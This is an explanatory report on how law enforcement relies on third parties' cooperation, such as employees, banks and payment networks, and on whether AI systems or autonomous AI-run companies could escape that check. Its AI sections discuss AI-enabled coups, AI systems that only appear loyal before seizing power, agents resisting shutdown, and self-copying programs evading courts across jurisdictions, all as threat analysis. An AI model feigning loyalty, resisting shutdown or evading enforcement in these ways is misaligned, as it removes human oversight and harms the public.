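# How law enforcement depends on other people's cooperation, and whether that holds for AI

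## The argument and the distinctions it needs

Law enforcement means making people and organisations comply with legal rules and with the orders that courts and agencies issue under them. Many people comply without pressure. When someone refuses, a court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, and can punish disobedience as contempt of court, with fines or jail. A company director who ignores an injunction still needs employees to run the plant, a bank to pay them and suppliers to deliver materials, and judges can give orders to them too.

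In this report, the *target* is the person, firm, official or system that an order is meant to stop or change. The *enforcer* is the court, agency or government that issues the order and has to make it effective. *Cooperation* is the ordinary work or service, paid or unpaid, that other people supply and that the target or the enforcer needs. A payroll clerk cooperates in this sense even if she disapproves of her employer.

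This mechanism matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems will have goals their developers did not intend, and will resist being corrected or switched off. A common answer is that societies already live with powerful entities that resist correction. When firms pursue profit in harmful ways or officials abuse their offices, legislators and courts correct them, often against their wishes. If that works on a multinational company, the argument goes, it should work on an AI system.

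AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace, contains a careful answer similar to this one. Grace takes the standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations are goal-directed. Their goals, such as maximising revenue, differ from what is good for humanity, and nobody has a procedure for giving them exactly the right ones. By the same reasoning, sufficiently capable corporations should take control of the future. Hardly anyone believes this, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. But she anticipates the reply that corporations are made of humans, so people can restrain them somewhat, and perhaps this is why they do not destroy the world. She points out that anyone who replies this way has to add that difference to the argument about AI.

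Writing it in gives something like this:

1. Enforcement against an unwilling target succeeds largely because the enforcer can address orders to people the target needs.
2. Some AI systems, and some people served by AI systems, will need such people less.
3. So enforcement loses its hold on them.

Step 1 is a claim about how law works now, and the word "largely" allows for other means. Step 2 is a forecast about only some systems. The conclusion is a matter of degree, because a target can need fewer people, or need them for fewer things, and still need some. The three steps concern what happens if an AI system or its owner wants to break the law, and they don't imply that AI systems will want to.

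No published text appears to set out all three steps for the enforcement of law. The closest is a passage in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic writes that people who grabbed power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. This need is a check on them, because the attempt becomes difficult or impossible once enough people refuse, and advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work instead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, had already made much the same case. Both texts follow a similar three-step argument, but they apply it to power grabs, and the refusals they have in mind come mostly from conscience or divided loyalty, whereas step 1 is about refusals that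 a court can command.

That legal half has to come from work unrelated to AI. In *Outcasting*, the Yale law professors Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) answer sceptics who say that international law is not real law because it has no police force. They argue that a legal system can enforce its rules without violence by *outcasting*, which means denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership. They trace the practice from medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church to the World Trade Organization. One limit they list for outcasting by outside parties is its reliance on cooperative benefits. A party that gains little from cooperation has little to lose by exclusion, which is quite close to step 3, with states in the place of AI systems.

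### The target's dependence and the enforcer's dependence

Both sides of an enforcement action need other people. The *target's dependence* is the target's need for other people's cooperation to keep acting. For example, a factory owner ordered to close cannot keep the line running if the operators stay at home. The *enforcer's dependence* is the enforcer's need for police, officials, banks and others to carry out its orders. A judge who orders the seizure of a debtor's car needs a bailiff to fetch it.

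The enforcer's dependence on other people and the target's can differ greatly in size. Hathaway and Shapiro describe an "enforcement chain", a series of rules in which the first tells people how to behave and the later ones enforce the earlier. In their example, the first rule forbids parking in front of a fire hydrant, the next requires the offender to pay a ticket, and a further one lets officials impound the car if the ticket goes unpaid. Enforcing these rules takes an officer to write the ticket, a clerk to notice that it hasn't been paid, and a driver to tow the car. The motorist needs almost no help to keep parking illegally. Officials can still impound the car, despite depending on more people than the motorist does, because the last link in the chain is physical force.

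International law is at the other extreme on the enforcer's side. Its institutions mostly leave enforcement to outsiders, usually states, so an international body that finds a violation can do little unless a state acts on it.

Often the court and the target of its order depend on the same person or institution. When a bank freezes a firm's account under a court order, it carries out the order by withdrawing a service the firm needs. This overlap is a bigger problem when the target is a head of government, because the police and officials who would have to carry out the order are the target's own subordinates.

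AI could reduce the enforcer's dependence on other people as well as the target's, with opposite effects on enforcement. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) considers AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, as enforcers. Agencies now detect and punish only some lawbreaking because human organisations have limited capacity. Agents working at superhuman speed and scale could find and penalise even the most minor infractions, which Kolt, following earlier writers, calls "perfect enforcement" and mostly regards as a danger. A government with such agents would need fewer inspectors and police officers. The three-step argument covers only the target's dependence, so it does not show who would win if neither the target nor the enforcer needed other people.

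### Four ways an order takes effect

Suppose a court orders a chemical company to stop discharging waste into a river. The discharge might end in any of these ways:

- **The target obeys willingly.** The managers think a court order settles the matter, and they close the valve.
- **The target fears a penalty.** The managers would rather carry on, but the fines would cost more than the discharge saves, or they might go to jail.
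- **Others stop serving the target.** The managers are unmoved. The operators will no longer open the valve, though, or the bank will no longer process the payroll, and the discharge ends for want of anyone to carry it out.
- **Someone physically prevents the target from acting.** Officers enter the plant and seal the pipe.

The argument is about the third way, in which others stop serving the target.

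This list combines two divisions from the literature. Kolt sorts theories of legal compliance by the target's reasons for complying. On the instrumental view, people respond to incentives. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin treated laws as a sovereign's commands backed by sanctions, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences. On the normative view, people comply because of what they believe about the law. H. L. A. Hart, the main source for this view, held that in a well-functioning legal system people take an "internal point of view", using the rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct. Hathaway and Shapiro instead classify what happens to people who have already disobeyed, distinguishing physical force from exclusion.

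Outcasting only partly matches the third way. When members of the World Trade Organization withdraw trade benefits from a state that keeps an unlawful tariff, the state can still collect the tariff. The withdrawal is a penalty that makes the tariff expensive and works through the state's wish to avoid that cost. The operators who leave the valve alone do something stronger, because they make the discharge impossible for a manager who cannot run the plant without them, whatever that manager wants.

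The third way is important for AI because it does not depend on the target's motives, while much of the legal writing on AI agents is about motives. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reviews the usual means of enforcement against a human agent and finds each of them hard to apply to AI agents. AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term could deter them, and they need not care about reputation either. Developers could try to build in such interests, but an agent that values its own money has conflicts of interest with the person it works for, and one that values its own freedom has a reason to resist being switched off.

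These difficulties affect the second way, fear of a penalty, but not the third. An agent that is completely indifferent to fines will still stop if nobody is willing to run the computers it needs. Kolt also says in both articles that people may be unable to shut down a sufficiently capable agent, which is a point about physical prevention. Proposals for "law-following AI" try to secure the first way by having developers design systems to obey the law even when they face no sanction. Someone could accept everything Kolt says about penalties and still reject step 2, or the reverse.

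In practice the four ways depend on one another. A fine is a threat only if somebody will collect it, which may mean the company's bank if the company refuses to pay. A jail sentence needs officers and jailers. So a firm that pays promptly may do so because it expects its bank to hand over the money if it refuses. A defender of step 1 can count that case as well, even though no employee or supplier left. But such cases also make step 1 harder to test, because from the outside this firm looks just like one that pays out of respect for the court.

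There is also a regress here, because the operators and the bank need their own reasons to obey the court. They may respect its authority or fear a contempt charge. The third way therefore still depends on willingness or fear, but in the people around the target, who often have much less at stake in the forbidden activity.

### A leader with AI staff, and an AI system acting for itself

Step 2 covers two cases that discussions of AI and power often treat as one. In the first, a human gives the orders and AI systems do what employees, officials or soldiers used to do. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that no human gave it, or continues a task that no human is supervising any more.

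The first case is the main concern of writers on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state. (Gradual disempowerment, the worry that people lose influence as institutions stop needing their labour, can involve either case.) Forethought observes that even dictators need personnel for military force, civil servants for government and a broad workforce for economic output. AI staff could instead be loyal to a single person. In one of its scenarios, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch, demands that they put presidential directives first with only minimal checks for legality, and replaces human staff despite resignations and media outcry. In another, a military buys robot soldiers whose developers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first.

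The target of enforcement in these scenarios is still a person. A judge can name the president in an order, and the president can fear prison. But AI has replaced the staff who might have refused to go along. Anthropic tries to restore some of that check by asking Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed. Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law. Whether a leader's AI staff would refuse an unlawful order then depends on their training.

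When an AI system acts for itself, the target is less obvious. Kolt gives an example that doesn't require superintelligence, in which a startup founder uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring people. One agent scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for ideas, and a third writes revenue forecasts for investors. Nobody oversees them after the founder's first instructions, and they might breach a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead an investor. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their formal status. But they are not legal persons, so an order has to go to someone else.

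The founder is the natural candidate, and American policy takes a similar approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a recent US order on AI as directing enforcement at the person who employs an AI agent. This assumes investigators can establish afterwards who deployed the agent and what authority it had. If they can, the case looks much like ordinary enforcement against an employer. But there is no leader to threaten if they can't establish this, or if the system has escaped the control of whoever deployed it. Enforcement then depends on the people who supply its chips and electricity, who may not know what they are running.

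One case can also turn into the other. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear to be loyal. The coup might well succeed for a time, with the systems carrying out the leader's orders until they took power for themselves.

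## How a court order reaches a firm through its staff and property

Harlow Heaters, an invented company, sells a portable heater that sometimes overheats and starts fires. One person owns and runs the company. Its sixty employees take orders through a website, pack the heaters in a warehouse and ship them to households and hardware shops. A federal agency sues and wins. The judge orders Harlow to stop selling the heater and to send a recall notice to every shop that stocks it. The owner thinks the agency is wrong about the fires and tells the staff to carry on as before.

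In the United States, the judge gets these powers largely from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern non-criminal cases in federal courts. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the rules that matter for Harlow.

### Whom the order binds

Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds only people who have actual notice of it, and only if they belong to one of these groups:

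- the parties to the case;
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys;
- other people "in active concert or participation" with anyone in the first two groups.

The company is the party here, but the order also binds the owner, as an officer, and a packer who has read it on the canteen noticeboard. The same rule requires the judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail in the order itself, so the packer can tell from it what she has to stop doing.

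The packer has to obey the order even though nobody sued her. *United States v. Diana Robinson* (2023), an opinion by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, on how far injunctions against companies extend, gives the traditional reason. It quotes a 1911 Supreme Court case, *Wilson v. United States*, which held that a command to a corporation is in effect a command to the people responsible for running it. If they block compliance, or fail to do what they can to bring it about, they are in contempt as much as the company is. The order also covers the third group because a defendant could otherwise get outsiders to do the forbidden thing.

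Once the staff have notice of the court order, the owner's refusal to obey it is no longer enough to keep heaters shipping. Employees have to process, pack and deliver each one, and each employee who does so would be personally disobeying a court. To convict a person of criminal contempt, a court needs proof that the order was lawful and reasonably specific and that the person wilfully violated it. A packer who has read the order and keeps packing comes close to meeting all of those conditions. She also has much less to gain than the owner, who keeps the profits while she gets her usual wage. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, describes the rule as covering employees "acting in that capacity", so a packer who resigns and doesn't go on helping has nothing more to fear from the order. The safest course for each employee is therefore to stop doing the work the owner needs.

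*Robinson* shows how far down a company's ranks an injunction can reach, and when it stops applying to staff. In 2017 the stun-gun maker TASER won an injunction against a competitor, Phazzer Electronics, where Diana Robinson answered phones, shipped stock and handled technical questions. The company shut down in 2018, and the man who had really been running it persuaded an acquaintance to start Phazzer-USA, which sold the stun guns the injunction prohibited. Robinson, by then working for related companies, helped Phazzer-USA order them from the manufacturer. A trial judge sentenced her to three weeks in prison for contempt. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the conviction because by 2019 she was no longer an employee of Phazzer Electronics, and she could not be helping a company that had stopped operating.

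This escape route is narrower than it looks. The court accepted that an injunction can bind a successor company that knows about it, as well as people who help the successor. The prosecutors had not argued the case that way, and it was too late to do so on appeal. In another case, over a child-labour injunction, the Tenth Circuit (2019) upheld a contempt order against the original contracting firm, one of the men the injunction had named, and a second company it had not named.

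Outsiders are harder for a court to bind. The Eleventh Circuit repeats an old warning that a court cannot "enjoin the world at large", since people who act independently have had no chance to defend themselves. Lexplug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc* summarizes a 1998 case in which a publisher had shipped nearly 6,000 copies of a book to distributors and shops before a court enjoined it. The court held that the injunction did not bind those who had already bought the copies. By the same reasoning, hardware shops that bought Harlow's heaters before the order could go on selling them. An order is more likely to bind a business that keeps providing a service to the defendant. Lexplug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* summarizes a case about a music website in which the judge found that the internet company CloudFlare was in active concert with the site's operators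 because it went on serving them after it knew of the order.

### From fines to a new manager

Suppose most of Harlow's staff stop work on the heater, but the owner's brother and four loyal packers carry on. Sales fall sharply but continue. The judge can now escalate, and can use several of the following measures at once.

The court first imposes a contempt fine, say $20,000 for every further day of sales. If Harlow's accountant pays it, the owner has a growing reason to give in, unless a day's sales earn more than the day's fine. If the owner forbids payment, the court has to collect from whoever holds Harlow's money.

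A judge who wants to threaten jail has to threaten the people who act for a company, because the company itself can't be jailed. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, supposedly complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. In *Wilson*, a company president was held in contempt for refusing to hand over the company's letter books. A court can jail someone for a fixed term to punish past disobedience, which is criminal contempt, or hold them until they comply, which is civil contempt.

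A real case shows what the second kind can do to a firm much like Harlow. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, won an injunction against Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals and its executives over unsupported claims about weight-loss products. The judge later found them in contempt and in May 2014 ordered a $40 million payment and a recall of four products. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Hi-Tech took 50 days to send any recall notices and kept no records of the follow-up calls it said it had made. The newspaper also reported that at a hearing that August, the judge said he would write an order for jail but wait nine days before filing it. In September he ordered two executives to jail until they completed the recall, and the FTC (2014) reported that both had surrendered.

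One condition for their release was that no shop still sold the products. A lawyer for one of them objected that there were thousands of shops and probably millions of bottles, some of them outside Hi-Tech's control. He had an interest in saying so, but the problem was real, because jail pressures the person inside to comply and this recall also needed shopkeepers who were under no such pressure. Enforcement was also slow. The FTC dated the violations to 2009, five years before anyone went to jail. After an appeal, the case went to trial in 2017, and the FTC announced that the court had found contempt and imposed sanctions.

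Jail also requires marshals and jailers, but with an ordinary business owner the more likely problem is that he still refuses to comply after he is jailed. Harlow's brother can then keep the warehouse running until the judge jails him as well.

Money in a bank is easier to seize because the owner doesn't have to agree. Rules 64 and 69 let a federal court use the procedures of the state where it sits, including *garnishment*, in which the court orders a third party who holds a debtor's money to hand it over. This depends on the bank's cooperation, but a bank that ignores such an order can end up owing the money itself, and it has little to gain by protecting a heater company. (Banks and suppliers may also drop a firm when no order binds them, but that is a separate mechanism.) Finding the money can be harder than seizing it. Rule 69 lets the creditor demand information from anyone, including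 the debtor, but some debtors are good at hiding assets. In the Western District of Wisconsin's *Chesemore v. Alliance*, the judge described a defendant whose "asset preservation techniques" had held off his and his wife's creditors.

Emptying the account leaves Harlow unable to pay its last packers, though it doesn't directly stop a sale. The packers then have to choose between working for the owner unpaid and leaving to earn their rent elsewhere.

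If that fails too, the judge can appoint a *receiver*, typically a lawyer or accountant, with legal authority to run the business in place of the owner. Harlow's sales end at this stage, because the receiver can dismiss the brother, change the warehouse locks and take the heater off the website. Under Rule 66, once the court has appointed a receiver, only a court order can end the case, so the parties can't get rid of him by a private deal. A receiver still needs cooperation from people who know the business. If the web administrator won't give up a password, the judge can hold her in contempt, or the receiver can ask the company that hosts the site to let him in.

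The recall notices are still unsent, but the court can use Rule 70 to get them sent. If a party doesn't perform a specific act required by a judgment in time, the court may appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense, with the same legal effect as if the party had done it. An outsider could therefore send the notices in Harlow's name. In *Morales Feliciano v. Hernandez Colon*, a case against the government of Puerto Rico, the court decided to appoint a special master under Rule 70 to sign a contract and oversee its performance. For property within its district, the court can transfer title through the judgment itself, without appointing anyone. Courts can also threaten to use the rule, as the District of Idaho did in 2021 when it told a stubborn defendant to perform or face the court's Rule 70 powers.

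Receivers and Rule 70 appointees are powerful because the court can replace them easily. If one accountant turns down the job, the judge can ask another. The owner has more trouble finding replacements, because he needs people who know Harlow's customers and systems and are willing to risk jail for him. But a substitute can't do everything. If only the owner knows the password to an account, and no company can reset it, an outsider with full legal authority can't get into it, and the judge's only remaining option is again to jail the owner.

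This evidence doesn't show how often court orders succeed, because written opinions mostly come from cases in which someone fought hard. Firms that gave in when the first order arrived leave much less of a record. The *Journal-Constitution* also called jail in the Hi-Tech case a rare step.

### A company with no one to jail

All these tools assume that humans are in charge of the company. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) considers what happens if none are. LoPucki, a law professor, defines an *algorithmic entity* as a company or other legal entity for which a computer program makes all the decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program but must no longer be able to modify it.

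The idea comes from another law professor, Shawn Bayern. Bayern (2014) proposed using a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of company whose owners have the title of "members". One version, which LoPucki thinks would work, goes like this:

1. A person sets up two LLCs, A and B, with agreements that put a program in control of each.
2. The person makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
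3. The person withdraws from both.

Each LLC still has a member, as the law requires, but no human is left. LoPucki also tested Delaware's rules for corporations by registering BA 230 Corporation, with a founding document that gave it no board of directors and made an LLC its manager. Delaware accepted this, and later accepted an annual report that named no director. This is decent evidence that a registry won't stop such a company, but weaker evidence of what a judge would do, because no court had to rule on it.

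Jail cannot work because there is nobody to lock up. Fines may not work either because, as Kolt points out, AI agents do not value money by default. LoPucki thinks a penalty might still change how the program pursues its goal, but that nothing can deter it from the goal itself.

Court orders are also harder to enforce against a program that can copy itself and register a new company for each copy. At the time, Delaware offered incorporation within an hour for $1,000. A person who runs three companies gives a court grounds for treating them as one, and recruiting other people to run them is slow and risky. If a program has copies in three jurisdictions, seizing the assets of one and revoking the charter of another doesn't affect the third. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities, and says that an entity with a copy in each would expect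 to survive in one. One is the average number of surviving copies; if the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%.

The tools aimed at property remain much more effective. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever assets and operations an entity keeps on its territory, and can make obedience a condition of doing business there. The jurisdiction that issued the entity's charter, and only that jurisdiction, can also revoke it, which ends the entity's legal existence. Of eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed, six let companies move their registration both in and out, so an entity could leave before a hostile government acted.

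A court can seize a bank account in a company's name without knowing who or what controls the company, if it can find the account and connect it to the right company. LoPucki reports an experiment by the researcher J. C. Sharman, who emailed 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries. Seventeen were willing to form a company for him without independent confirmation of his identity. He went on to form two companies. One, in Nevada, got an account at a top-five US bank on the basis of an unnotarised scan of a driving licence with an old address. A program with several such companies could spread its money among accounts that a court would struggle to link.

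In principle, a receiver could help here too. He could take over the company's contracts and bank account without having to persuade the program of anything. The program might then keep running but be unable to spend the company's money or sign anything in its name. Copies of the program are a problem for him, but the successor rule in *Robinson* could help courts deal with them. The rule depends on whether there is "a substantial continuity of identity" between the old company and the new, and two companies running the same program in the same business have a lot of continuity.

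LoPucki's entities still employ people. In an example LoPucki borrows from Bayern, a program runs a network of vending machines and pays humans to install and stock them. LoPucki adds that human agents could open the entity's bank accounts, meet its customers and appear in court for it. Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction would bind any of these people who had notice of it. Harlow's packers stopped because they could be held in contempt themselves, and they would have faced the same risk if a program had been giving the orders. The lack of a human controller therefore matters most for a business that operates entirely online, because it may have no such workers.

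Bayern sees few drawbacks in letting software run companies, since a program can already do nearly everything a company can do if it has one willing human, or one existing company, to act for it. LoPucki replies that the government can threaten the willing human. That seems right about deterrence. But giving a program a legal form also exposes it to the courts. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that software with an LLC can own property, sue and be sued. A judge can then name the LLC in an order and look for property that belongs to it.

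Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, doubts that the structure is legal, arguing that American statutes allow an LLC to exist without members only briefly. LoPucki also questions Bayern's reading of those statutes, but the pair of LLCs that own each other avoids the problem because neither is ever without a member. Others expect judges to find a way to block the result, because it is too far from legal experience or because they fear robots taking over. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects those objections.

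The last dispute is about whether legislatures could fix this. Bayern says they can easily amend the LLC statutes if they dislike the result. LoPucki thinks this is hopeless. Governments earn money by selling company registrations and compete to impose the fewest restrictions, so a ban in one place would send buyers elsewhere. But his own survey gives Bayern some support, because five of the eight foreign jurisdictions required a human representative when another company was in control. LoPucki answers that most of these people can be hired and replaced at will, and that some professional directors have held more than 4,000 posts each. These representatives would probably do as the program told them on an ordinary day, but it is less clear that they would after a judge served them with an injunction. LoPucki himself cites investigators who found that front men usually give up and confess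 when the police come.

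## Cutting a firm off from banks, suppliers and customers

The judge in Harlow's case could give orders to its packers and empty its bank account because both were in the United States. A website that sells Viagra to Americans may belong to a business in Russia and use a server in Brazil and a bank in Azerbaijan. An American injunction has little force in those countries. But the website still needs someone to take its customers' card payments, and American officials and trademark owners can pressure the companies those payments pass through.

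### Gatekeepers

The legal theory behind this approach comes from the law professor Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. One form of this, which he called *gatekeeper liability*, falls on private third parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Such a *gatekeeper* might be an accountant whose signature a company needs before it can publish its annual report.

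Legislators turn to gatekeepers when penalties against the wrongdoer don't work. He may be too poor to pay damages, or he may earn so much that no realistic fine would deter him. Online, he may be impossible to find. According to *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (MacCarthy, 2010), the usual rationale for recruiting internet companies is that they can find wrongdoers whom governments cannot easily find. A gatekeeper is also easier to deter, for the same reason that Harlow's packers were. An accountant, for example, earns only a fee from a client's fraud and could lose her career over it.

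Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it.
2. Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
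4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

He also weighed the friction that such duties cause between gatekeepers and their innocent customers.

The strategy can fail even if nearly everyone cooperates, because the firm may find another supplier. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) uses an example from Kraakman in which an auditor refuses to approve a fraudulent sale of securities, so the seller goes to another auditor. The seller needs only one auditor to say yes. If he can approach three, and each has an independent 95% chance of refusing, all three will refuse about 86% of the time. If he can approach a hundred, the chance that they all refuse is under 1%. Real refusals are not independent, because a new rule or a scandal can deter a whole industry at once, which is what an enforcer hopes for.

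The law can also take away the alternatives. Van Loo points out that the New York Stock Exchange could not act as a gatekeeper in the early 1900s, because someone it turned away could trade in brokers' offices, in coffee houses or on the street, where most of the city's securities deals happened. Reforms over the following decades made the exchanges harder to avoid, and in 1983 a federal law required every broker to register.

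A *bottleneck* is a necessary input with few suppliers, so stopping them stops the activity. How useful a bottleneck is to an enforcer depends on how many suppliers are willing to serve the target, how much time and money the target would lose by switching suppliers, and how many of them the enforcer's order can reach. An order that reaches every supplier can work even if there are thousands of them.

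A target can also escape by no longer needing the supplier. Zittrain describes this happening with music and film piracy. Large-scale copying used to require heavy investment in copying and distribution, so pirates needed a business. The internet let strangers do the same thing through many small favours to each other. Copyright owners won a Supreme Court case in 2005 against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but Zittrain says the victory had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. The newest programs often had no central service to shut down. (US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a blockchain program for obscuring payments, later ran into a similar problem.)

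### Large firms as gatekeepers

Another weakness of auditors is that the company they audit pays them. In 2012 the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to withhold its approval, and Van Loo notes that Facebook could then have hired a different firm.

Van Loo argues that American regulators have found stronger gatekeepers in the largest companies in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals. Regulators require these companies to inspect their business partners and punish those that break the law, usually by refusing to do business with them. These gatekeepers are the smaller firm's customers or control its access to customers, so it has much more to lose from a refusal. A laboratory that Pfizer removes from its list of approved suppliers can't easily find a comparable customer.

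The case of Capital One, a credit card company, shows how regulators make a firm take this role seriously. Capital One had hired an independent call centre to sell payment-protection products to customers with low credit scores. Some of the sellers went off Capital One's script and said the products were free, though customers paid about $140 million for them over two years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found no fault with the script but blamed Capital One for poor supervision. The company paid $25 million in penalties, which it could not recover from anyone else. It also agreed to audit such contractors on site and to keep the right to end their contracts if they broke the rules.

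Citibank reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. But the telemarketers knew which calls the reviewers would hear, and used a misleading script on the others. Citibank paid a $35 million penalty. Its power to drop the telemarketing firm was of little use while it didn't know about the misconduct, which is the problem that Kraakman's condition about detection addresses.

The arrangement probably works less well against a business partner that is hard to replace. BP had hired Transocean, one of the world's largest operators of offshore drilling rigs, to drill the well that caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Regulators brought cases against both companies rather than relying on BP to discipline a contractor of that size. BP paid close to $20 billion and Transocean $1.4 billion. Van Loo considers the whole practice too new and too little studied for strong conclusions about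 its merits. His cases are better evidence that regulators have recruited these firms than of how much wrongdoing the firms prevent.

### Three banks behind the spam

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by the computer scientists Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, measured a bottleneck directly. It traced everything that a business advertising by spam email needs to make a sale. The spammers mostly earned commissions from "affiliate programs", organisations that designed the online shops, arranged card payments and had the goods shipped.

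The researchers worked in four steps:

1. **Collecting spam.** From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly 970 million web addresses from spam. They used seven outside feeds and their own captive copies of botnet software, which turns hijacked computers into spam senders.
2. **Visiting the sites.** Automated browsers followed the links. The web domains they covered accounted for 98% of the addresses.
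3. **Grouping the shops.** Software clustered pages with similar content, and the researchers matched the clusters to 45 affiliate programs and shop brands. Thirty sold pharmaceuticals, ten sold replica luxury goods and five sold counterfeit software.
4. **Buying things.** They attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 went through the authorisation stage and 56 settled. The company that issued the cards gave them the transaction records, which identified the seller's bank.

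One of their examples begins with a Viagra advertisement sent by a botnet called Grum. The link led to a shop called Pharmacy Express, whose domain name came from a Russian registrar. A machine in China directed visitors to a web server in Brazil, and a server in Turkey took the order. The payment went to Azerigazbank in Baku, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai.

Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. They were Azerigazbank, DnB Nord in Latvia, and a bank in St Kitts and Nevis. Levchenko and colleagues count 13 banks in all, although their list has 14 entries. The researchers couldn't see how much each shop sold, so they calculated the 95% by weighting each shop by how much spam advertised it. They also assumed that every shop in a program used the same bank, and their purchases turned up only two exceptions.

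Other inputs looked concentrated too, but they were much easier to replace:

| Input | Share of the largest supplier | Alternatives | Cost of replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain names | Almost 40% (a Russian registrar) | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a name in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% (a Romanian provider) | Thousands of hosting firms and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month |
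| Card payments | Over 60% (Azerigazbank) | Thousands of banks, few of them willing | Five days to several weeks, plus set-up fees |

If the Russian registrar had cut off every spammer, 40% of the shops would have needed new domain names, which they could have bought cheaply the same day. The banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly accept these shops as customers, and because opening an account meant convincing several institutions, including a card network. Only Visa and Mastercard had enough Western cardholders to be worth using.

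The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, and many programs stayed with the same bank. Levchenko and colleagues name nine that moved. Six went to other banks already in the study, and three, all large pharmacy programs, went to Bank Standard in Azerbaijan, the only new bank to appear. This suggests that willing banks were scarce, though the programs had not yet faced a concerted campaign that would have made them search harder.

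Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could stop the trade by persuading the sellers' banks one at a time. Persuading a bank would probably take longer than a seller would need to open a new account, and the sales might not be illegal where the bank was. They proposed that American banks that issue cards should refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted banks. A few test purchases would be enough to update the blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks.

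### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Trademark owners and the card networks soon tried a version of this, filing targeted complaints from late 2011 against the accounts that spam-advertised shops used to receive card payments. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, tracked the results in *Priceless* (2012). Over two years they placed 676 orders with 40 pharmacy and software programs, and 429 succeeded, with payments going through 30 different banks. They also learned the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints.

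To start a complaint, a brand owner made a test purchase from the seller. The card network used the transaction to identify the seller's bank and told the bank to deal with the account or face fines. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to serve merchants. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. Because the network's rules bind every member bank by contract, a complaint filed in the United States reached banks in Riga and Baku that an American judge could not command.

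Banks that serve risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller who loses its account with the bank is likely to lose that money too, which McCoy and colleagues say could exceed $1 million.

They compared accounts that had received complaints with accounts that went out of use without one, and recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from the same program:

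| Next purchases | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| None succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints usually led a program to lose its bank, but they put far fewer programs out of business, at least judging by whether purchases still succeeded. Among pharmacies, purchases stopped succeeding slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Purchases from software programs stopped succeeding more often after a complaint, but that comparison is based on only 16 accounts.

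The evidence that complaints destroyed much of the software trade comes largely from what its participants wrote at the time. In late November 2011, the operators of a program called OEMPay told their affiliates that the bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. One participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the software programs had closed. A few had in fact carried on, but many of the researchers' own orders were also failing. One of the Latvian banks these programs used collapsed at about the same time in an unrelated banking crisis, so the complaints may not have been the only cause.

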